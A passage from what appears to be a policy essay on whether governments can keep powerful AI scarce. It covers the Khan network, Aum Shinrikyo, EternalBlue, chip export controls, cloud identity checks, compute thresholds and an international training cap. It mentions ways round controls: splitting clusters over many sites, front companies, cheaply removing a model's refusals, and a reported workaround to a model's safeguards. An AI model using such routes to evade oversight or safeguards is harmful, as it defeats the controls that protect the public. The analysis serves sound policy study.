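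| Libya | A 10,000-centrifuge plant, uranium gas and a bomb design | Never finished a working plant, and gave up in December 2003 |

All his known customers were governments. The Libyan order also left many traces, because 10,000 centrifuges with about 100 parts each would have needed about a million parts. A Malaysian factory made some of the parts, and its representatives later said they had believed they were making them for the oil and gas industry. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists 13 countries where companies or other bodies made or shipped equipment for Libya.

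The business ran for about 16 years, although intelligence agencies had been watching Khan since before it began. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep monitoring him. Western agencies then apparently missed his switch from buying to selling. By 2000 the British and Americans knew he was supplying Libya, and they eventually had informers inside the network. In October 2003 they had the German ship BBC China stop at an Italian port, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. President Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

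It is hard to say how much the sales helped. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan took about six years to build a centrifuge from them, while countries that developed a simpler centrifuge on their own took two years on average. Every customer also used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and what they learned about the machines later helped them sabotage Iran's centrifuges.

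"Slowed" is probably too strong. Montgomery himself says that the countries most likely to seek help are often the worst placed to use it, so their slow progress may have had more to do with their own limitations than with what Khan sold them. Iran's enrichment programme at Natanz also grew out of Khan's designs. But Libya shows how little a large payment can buy. It paid $100 million by the CIA's estimate, or $200 million by the Libyans' own, and according to the IAEA it needed about three years to get a single centrifuge through a test.

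Much of what Libya lacked was tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of this as knowledge that people haven't put into words, and perhaps can't, so documents and files can't fully convey it. Engineers learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. An article in a CIA journal concludes that lacking it probably won't stop a secret weapons programme, but will make the programme cost more, take longer and fail more often early on.

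Investigators could seize Khan's centrifuge parts, but nobody can be sure that they recovered every copy of the designs. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on nuclear weapon design, was in electronic form. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that Swiss investigators decrypted files belonging to three of Khan's associates and found designs for smaller, more sophisticated bombs than the one Libya had plans for.

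### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with germs

Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult cited earlier as an example of money without expertise, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The most detailed study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarises what the interviews revealed about the biological programme.

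In 1990 the sect tried to make botulinum toxin, and produced perhaps 450 tonnes of yellow liquid. The liquid didn't sicken mice, or a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. The sect still sprayed it from trucks around the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it tried anthrax, using a vaccine strain that doesn't cause the disease. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but didn't test them until after the sect's nerve gas attack two years later.

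The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, but had no practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, speaking at the launch of the study's first edition, said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The sect did have trained chemists, and its chemical programme partly succeeded. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. This terrible toll was still far short of the apocalypse the sect wanted to start.

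Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the sect's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be much harder to make than many people claim. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, drew a similar lesson and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek is more cautious. He thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped the sect even if it had started with a dangerous strain, but he also thinks that the sect often bungled the work and that a later group might make fewer mistakes.

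An AI adviser's effect would have depended on how many of those obstacles it could help with. Suppose an attack involves five obstacles, and a group has a 30% chance of getting past each. The group would succeed about 0.2% of the time. If better advice raised all five chances to 60%, it would succeed about 8% of the time. If advice raised two of them to 90% but didn't help with the other three, which depend on laboratory skill, it would succeed about 2% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the need for laboratory skill reduces the danger from a knowledgeable AI without removing it. Some of Aum's mistakes didn't involve laboratory skill. Anyone competent could have told the sect what the healthy mice meant, though it might not have listened.

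### Encryption and cheap computers

For decades, governments could largely keep strong encryption to themselves, because research on it required special machines or computers that cost millions. That began to change in the late 1970s, when researchers at MIT published RSA, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition under its export law, and in the 1990s it generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter.

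RSA made little difference to the public until home computers were fast enough to use it, around 1990. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program based on it, and copies soon went abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed a newer version's code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and scanned it into computers in Europe.

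Cheap computing also made the permitted keys useless. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It cracked a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and could have tried all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in 12 seconds. Foreign customers could get stronger protection elsewhere, so they had little reason to buy American software. American companies complained about lost sales, some courts ruled that computer code was protected speech, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

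Losing control of encryption did less harm than officials had feared, mainly because of its offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. The same machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key, yet an ordinary computer can use such a key with little extra work. Faster computers therefore helped people protecting data much more than people trying to break in. Every bank now uses encryption, although criminals do too. If cheap computers had helped codebreakers more, losing control would have been a disaster.

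In 2015, researchers found that the controls had also left behind a flaw that let attackers trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade keys from the 1990s.

### A stolen digital weapon

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency. One of them, EternalBlue, could take over Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed the fix.

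Within three weeks, criminals were using EternalBlue to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers and demand ransoms. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts before a British researcher found a way to stop it. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It combined EternalBlue with other tools and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. North Korea and Russia both denied responsibility.

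None of these attackers had to discover the flaw themselves. But the worst damage apparently came from states, which already had skilled hackers and knew how to build an attack around the stolen tool. The criminals who used it first made a modest income. The security company Symantec later found that a hacking group linked to China was using versions of some of the NSA's tools at least a year before the leak, so the NSA may have lost exclusive use of them before it knew.

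EternalBlue depended on one known flaw, so installing the fix made a computer immune to it (though NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords). Defenders wouldn't have that advantage against a leaked AI model that is good at finding flaws, because fixing one flaw wouldn't stop it from finding others.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin asks in *Power to the People* (2020) why violent groups take up some technologies and ignore others. She distinguishes closed technological revolutions, such as nuclear weapons, in which governments restrict access, from open ones, such as dynamite, in which the public can buy and modify the technology.

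Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. By 1934 bombers had used it in 52 countries, and Cronin finds that attacks became more common as its price fell. Anarchist publications contributed to the attacks by encouraging its use. The Soviet Union at first kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret, then gave it to allies and foreign fighters in return for influence. The rifle was cheap, durable and easy to use, and Cronin links its spread to insurgents succeeding more often after 1945.

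She says the technologies that attract such groups are, among other traits, cheap, easy to buy, simple to use, easy to hide, useful for many things, and usually not cutting-edge. Open-weight AI models fit most of this list fairly well, including the last item, since they are typically a few months behind the best models. They are harder to use than a rifle, and the largest need expensive servers.

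Luigi Lonardo, who reviewed the book, objected that Cronin implies the link between access and violence instead of explaining it. The objection is reasonable, because something else, such as the growth of industrial cities, could have affected both the price of dynamite and the number of bombings. Still, dynamite and the Kalashnikov show that a useful technology can reach violent groups all over the world with hardly any theft, since commercial sellers spread dynamite and a government gave away Kalashnikovs. Downloadable AI models spread in much the same way, because their developers choose to publish them. Neither weapon caused anything close to the devastation Bostrom has in mind, though anarchists with dynamite did kill heads of state.

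### Which comparisons fit AI

| Technology | Can anyone see and count the key input? | Can people copy the product? | Unwritten skill needed | Can defenders catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: enriched uranium, plutonium and centrifuge parts | The designs, but not the bombs | A lot | Barely |
| Biological weapons | Poorly, because the equipment has many ordinary uses | Yes, living agents multiply | A lot | Slowly |
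| Sarin | Partly, through its ingredients | No | Some chemical training | Partly |
| Strong encryption | No, once home computers could run it | Yes | Little to use it | It mostly helps defenders |
| Leaked hacking tools | No | Yes | Some | Yes, if people install fixes |
| Dynamite and the Kalashnikov | Partly, but there are too many | Only in a factory | Little | Partly |
| AI chips | Yes in large clusters, hardly in single servers | No, few factories can make them | Some, more for large clusters | Depends on what the chips run |
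| AI weights | No | Yes | Little to run them | Faster against hacking than against disease |
| AI training know-how | No | Only what people have written down | A lot at the frontier | Mostly by staying ahead |

**Chips are most like Khan's centrifuges.** Both are physical goods from specialised factories, and their shipments can be traced, so smugglers of both have needed front companies and false paperwork. But a group needs thousands of centrifuges before they are any use. By common estimates of their output, eight of the centrifuges Libya ordered would have taken more than a century to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, while eight H100s can run one of the largest open models on the day they arrive. The chips also come in working machines with a manual, unlike Khan's centrifuges. The comparison therefore works well for clusters of thousands of chips but poorly for a single server.

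**Model weights are most like the NSA's hacking tools.** Both are files that can spread after a single leak, and people who couldn't have made them can use them right away. The argument from tacit knowledge is also weakest here. A centrifuge blueprint leaves out much of what its designers knew, so the buyer has to relearn it, but a model's weights already contain all the abilities it gained in training, and the buyer doesn't need to understand how the developers produced them. The main difference from EternalBlue is that a large model needs expensive hardware. In that respect it is more like RSA in the 1970s, when anyone could read about the method but few people had a computer that could run it comfortably.

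**Only some AI know-how has been published.** The published part, such as the design of the Transformer, is like encryption research, and no export rule is likely to make it secret again. The unpublished part is closer to the practical knowledge that Khan's customers lacked. People learn how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, or which data to use, mostly through practice, so a group that stole the documents would still make many expensive mistakes.

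Tacit knowledge may not remain a barrier, though. AI developers keep turning skills into software that others can use, and AI models can now diagnose failed training runs, whereas centrifuges couldn't diagnose their own failures. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because tacit knowledge is so hard to transfer. But he mostly considers AI as a tool for detecting secret programmes or spreading disinformation, and doesn't examine the effects of AI that can coach a beginner through each step. Such coaching would still have to be in words or pictures, so it would probably help more with writing code than with growing bacteria.

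### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous technology that governments have contained. More than eighty years after the first test, few states have them, and there is no credible evidence that a terrorist group has ever obtained enough material for a bomb.

Some terrorist groups have tried to get uranium. Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia to look for it. An al-Qaeda defector told the FBI that Osama bin Laden had paid $1.5 million in 1993 for a cylinder that was supposed to contain uranium but didn't. These groups had money and motive but couldn't get the material, so the absence of nuclear terrorism is decent evidence that controlling a scarce physical input works.

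The absence of terrorist nuclear attacks doesn't prove that the risk was tiny, though. If the chance of an attack had been 6% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of going fifty years without one.

The main weakness in the comparison with AI is that the amount of material a bomb needs doesn't keep shrinking. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough to make one. If that amount fell tenfold every year, as Epoch AI estimates the compute needed for a given AI capability does, 25 grams would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have almost no hope of finding it. A thief can also copy stolen model weights, which is impossible with a bomb. And because highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, any private buyer looks suspicious, whereas thousands of ordinary companies buy AI chips.

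People who favour the nuclear comparison can reply that it was meant to cover only the most advanced models. The largest training runs still need huge, visible sites, and inspectors could count chips as they already count uranium. That seems right, and it makes nuclear history a reasonable guide to who can build the newest models, though a poor guide to who can run last year's.

Controls also need time to adapt. Montgomery points out that governments tightened nuclear export rules after discovering Iraq's secret programme and again after Khan's network came to light, and he expects them to respond to new technologies in the same way. With centrifuges they had time to respond, because Libya still had no working plant almost twenty years after its officials first met Khan. But criminals were using EternalBlue less than three weeks after it leaked, and a leaked AI model would probably spread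 at least as fast.

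## Can governments and companies keep the tools scarce?

Lawmakers wrote most of the controls in force in December 2026 to hold back China or to make large developers more careful, and few of the controls target small groups such as gangs or sects. They still affect small groups, which depend on what larger actors sell, publish or fail to protect. But a small group needs only one route to the tools, so closing one delays it only until another becomes available.

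### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may export advanced AI chips. A seller that needs a licence has to name the buyer and the use, and BIS can refuse or attach conditions.

The rules have changed repeatedly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for these chips almost everywhere in the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Its replacement, the November rule that covers Singapore and four other countries, adds a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. It also requires chip factories anywhere to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips designed by a company that BIS hasn't cleared.

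Policy on sales to China has also gone back and forth. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller can ship to China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how many chips China received legally.

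Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200 chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Purchases for use within the United States need no export licence, so export controls directly affect small groups mostly in embargoed countries and places BIS considers risky. The indirect effect may be larger, because Moonshot and Zhipu publish some of the best open models, and a chip shortage at these companies also delays the people who download their models.

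Both effects weaken as the compute needed to build powerful AI falls. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a project that needs 6,400 H100s now will need 64 in two years. Those would fit in eight servers, and BIS can't realistically investigate every sale of eight servers.

Licences also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The exemption for American companies could give US cloud firms an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Chinese buyers who can't get American chips have more reason to buy Huawei's, and those sales help Huawei improve its chips.

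Chip factories are harder to replace than chip sellers. Only a few can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from even fewer suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. The Match Act, also headed for the defence bill, would tighten limits on selling those machines to China. Controls on chipmaking can remain effective for years because a new supplier takes so long to build, but they don't affect who buys the chips that already exist.

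### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, the last of the three bills, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that advanced chips sent abroad stay where they should. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

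The signals would work because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets a signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the two messages together can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the secret key that signs the answers. A smuggler can also hide the chip's location by unplugging it from the internet, but the server's records would show that it had gone silent.

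In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about this, but a later announcement supports his account. According to Eastland, Nvidia said on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can report where their processors are.

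*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text would let Commerce choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals, and would give it up to a year to impose either. Someone who knows when an inspector is coming can move the chips, or set out dummies as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this is a practical problem rather than a legal one.

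Reporting which country a chip is in reveals little about its owner's work, so the loss of privacy is fairly small. For the same reason, it reveals little about a small group. A sect with two servers in Manila would pass every check as long as the servers stayed there, and the bill wouldn't cover servers that a sect bought and kept in Ohio.

All of these measures need people to follow up on them. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS carried out 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and that officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. If there were a dozen such officers,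 each did about 135 checks, covering every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, four former officials, speaking anonymously, say the department got weaker as its task grew, losing up to 50 skilled staff in 18 months. Its Bureau of Industry and Security went more than a year, from October 2025, without adding any company to its blacklist. Meanwhile, The Atlantic's sources say, three or four agents at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce cited serious threats against him and said it had increased the number of agents, but gave no figures.

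Penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, so the enforcement record is not uniformly bad. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more agents, which would more than double the force. Hiring them would probably do more to reduce smuggling in the next year or two than adding another rule.

### Rented computing

A group that rents chips avoids customs and inspectors, but the cloud company could check its identity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any whose work could produce a large AI model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The proposal was still not law in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers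 report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

BIS's rule of November 2026 is stricter but narrower, covering data centres that rent a lot of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already over the rule's limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters have to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

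The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That many chips can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, nearly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, 750 chips will be able to do in late 2027 what 7,500 can do now.

The rule may not survive in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests BIS doubted that it already had the authority. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it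 also needed the Senate's approval. BIS (2026) presents its rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions.

Neither the 2024 proposal nor the new rule would require a cloud company to check an American gang. A rule covering all customers would have to make cloud companies ask who really owns each customer and flag large orders. A competent front company could still pass, since renting chips for 1,000 copies of Ergo costs $190,000 a month, much like an ordinary start-up's bill. But the checks would leave a record for investigators and deter people who couldn't set up a convincing front.

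A rule requiring cloud providers to flag large orders needn't intrude much on privacy, because the provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and doesn't have to read the customer's data. Small cloud companies would find the paperwork harder than Amazon would, and some customers would move to providers in countries without such a rule. As the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls, the threshold for flagging orders has to fall too, until the rule covers nearly every customer.

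### Laws that depend on training compute

Some laws apply only to models above a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

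None of these laws requires anyone to get permission before training a model. They inform governments about the largest developers and give those developers reasons to be careful, but they don't make AI scarce.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate every year. At October's rental price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million and 10²⁶ about $190 million. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year. If the amount of computing a dollar can rent grew at the same rate, these costs would drop to about $2.6 million and $26 million in five years. The European law would then apply to universities and mid-sized companies whose models nobody still considers dangerous.

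Better algorithms would let developers train models as dangerous as today's best while staying below a fixed compute threshold. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁵ in roughly one to two years.

People who modify an existing model can also stay below the limits. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

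The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it on other grounds. Lowering the threshold would catch methods that need less compute but burden more researchers. Testing what models can do would be more accurate, but regulators can test only the models they know about. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has the same limitation, because its audits would apply to the largest developers, which are already well known. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the bill would require these audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

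### Training spread over many sites

Thresholds and inspections both depend on large training runs happening in large, visible places. Ordinary training needs such a place because the chips have to exchange results after every step, and a step may take only seconds.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites average their changes and start again from the result. A model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 144 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can send in about 19 minutes. If each step takes 10 seconds, sharing after every step would leave the chips idle 99% of the time, compared with about 19% when sharing after every 500 steps. Compressing the changes reduces the idle time further.

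| Run | Weights | Training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

These are two of the best-known training runs done over the internet. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute in the European threshold and a two-hundredth of that in California's, and renting that compute at October's price would have cost about $900,000. Both teams worked openly, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used the method to hide a run.

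Someone could still hide a large cluster by splitting it across many sites. A single cluster of 6,400 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, including cooling. If it were divided among 40 sites, each would hold 160 chips and use 250 kilowatts, about as much as a small factory. Power companies and people studying satellite images probably wouldn't notice a site that size. But every site needs someone to look after it, so adding sites also adds people who might talk.

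BIS anticipated part of this in its November rule, which counts the combined capacity of data centres that work together, so a company can't escape the limit just by dividing its chips among several buildings. Investigators would still have to discover that the buildings were connected.

### Keeping closed models closed

The law requires little of companies that hold valuable weights. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models above its threshold, and California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law specifies one of RAND's security levels. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the administration repealed the rule.

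Guarding weights also gets harder as models shrink. A thief limited to one megabyte per second would need almost a week to copy Ergo, but only about six hours to copy a model that fits on a gaming card. Stricter security denies outside researchers access they need for safety work, and small developers struggle to pay for it.

Companies and governments can also restrict who uses a finished model. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Later that month, the administration had OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Lau and colleagues.

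The government order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how fast such restrictions can take effect. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a workaround for Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, so the administration imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users in real time, so it cut off everyone. The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the workaround.

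The order also shows what can go wrong. A legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets the newest models, with no law or process behind it. When release is restricted, whoever chooses the approved users decides who gets an advantage, and large companies already on good terms with the government are likely to be chosen.

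### Distillation and open releases

The White House addressed distillation in an April 2026 memo, and sanctions are still pending. Under a bill from October, NIST, the US standards agency, would help companies defend themselves against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The companies can already ban suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning and spoil the answers they give to suspected copiers. These measures can also affect legitimate researchers, because a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions looks much like a copier. How much the measures delay China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, and if Lambert is right, the delay is small. Sanctions would matter even less to a small group that copies one narrow skill.

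Limits on open release would affect small groups more, but no American law forbids publishing a model's weights. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against such limits for the time being and recommended watching for evidence that would justify them. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models. In Europe, developers may publish open models above the threshold but must meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

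One reasonable proposal is to delay only releases that would greatly improve on existing open models at biology or hacking. But the United States can't apply this test to Moonshot in China or Mistral in France. If American companies alone had to wait, their customers would switch to foreign models, and a malicious group would lose almost nothing.

### Agreements between countries

Any limit that only one country imposes has this weakness, so some proposals would bind all the leading AI powers. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, published one of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where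 inspectors can monitor it.

Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stayed below the limit couldn't train a large model in secret any time soon. It could still run one, because sixteen H100s have enough memory for nearly 100 copies of Ergo.

Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective over time. If they make training three times more efficient each year, then in about four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what one of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves now. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction is the hardest part to accept or enforce, because it would outlaw work that a few people can do with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips. No government has proposed anything close to the draft.

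A few governments already have parts of a chip registry. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says his government knows exactly how data centres there use their advanced chips. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong says it will help American officials carry out checks. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1% of the chips are used there, because most go straight to other countries. A registry would therefore have to track where the chips go, because they may never enter the country named on the invoice. Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use.

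The two agreements of September 2026 do much less. The United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, but they announced no cap on training, no count of chips and no inspections. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American companies signed four days later, is voluntary. AP reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those promises may make the companies more careful, but they don't limit chip sales or open releases. Zhipu, Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon, which all published large models in 2026, didn't sign it.

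### Months or years

The delay that controls buy is the time between a new ability's first appearance in a closed model and the day a small group can have it. It depends on the quickest route:

delay = min(t_use, t_steal, t_download, t_train)

Here t_use is the time until the group can misuse a hosted model with that ability, t_steal is the time until it can steal the weights, t_download is the time until an equally good open model comes out, and t_train is the time until the group can afford to train its own.

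Recently t_download, the time until a comparable open model is released, has been about half a year. Perfect security for weights would therefore delay small groups by at most about half a year, as long as developers keep releasing open models. To estimate t_train, the time until a small group can afford to train a comparable model itself, suppose the compute costs $430 million today and hardware performance per dollar rises 49% a year. The cost would fall to $1 million in about two years if better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold each year, or in about four years if they cut it threefold. If open releases stopped everywhere and hosted models resisted misuse, securing the weights could therefore delay small groups by two to four years.

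The estimates below are rough judgements, and each assumes that the other controls stay as they are unless the row says otherwise.

| Control | Likely delay for a small group | Why it isn't longer |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and location checks | None for a server bought at home; months or years for thousands of chips in an embargoed country | Legal purchases at home, and the falling number of chips needed |
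| Limits on chip factories and their machines | Years, but only for training at the frontier | Other countries eventually build their own |
| Identity checks on rented chips | Weeks to months | Front companies, and providers elsewhere |
| Compute thresholds | None directly | They don't stop anyone from training |
| Security for weights | Up to half a year | An equally good open model comes out |
| Restricted release of hosted models | One to a few months | Leaked access, and rivals' models |
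| Measures against distillation | Up to three months | Followers have other ways to improve |
| One country's limit on open releases | Under three months | Other countries' developers publish |
| A limit on open releases by every leading country, with secure weights | Two to four years | Training becomes cheap enough |
| An international cap on training | Years, while governments enforce it | Better algorithms, and hidden clusters |

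The three-month estimate for distillation comes from the forecast that the lag of Chinese models could grow from around six months to nine. That forecast includes the effect of Chinese developers' shrinking access to rented chips, so three months probably overstates distillation's effect.

Unlike the other controls, an international cap would delay the new ability itself, for the leading laboratories as well as for everyone else. It would also have the largest drawbacks, because it would prevent useful AI from being built and give power to inspectors.

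Limits on chipmaking are the only controls governments have adopted that could delay the spread of these tools by years, and they do little about the models people can already run.

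## If the spread cannot be stopped, how can society withstand it?

Most controls that governments and companies could adopt would delay a small group by months, so a lot depends on what everyone else does in that time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks governments should concentrate on using it well instead of trying to restrict dangerous AI forever.

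### What the buffer is for

The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what a new capability will let criminals do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Society is ready in time if

time needed to adapt < date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Toner supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and they can get an earlier warning by testing how much their models help beginners with dangerous tasks. She believed in 2025 that the warning had already come for models that help beginners make known pathogens, so by her account that buffer began well over a year ago.

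She opposes permanent restriction because, as the cost of a fixed capability falls, the rules would have to cover more people and would work less well. She thinks export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

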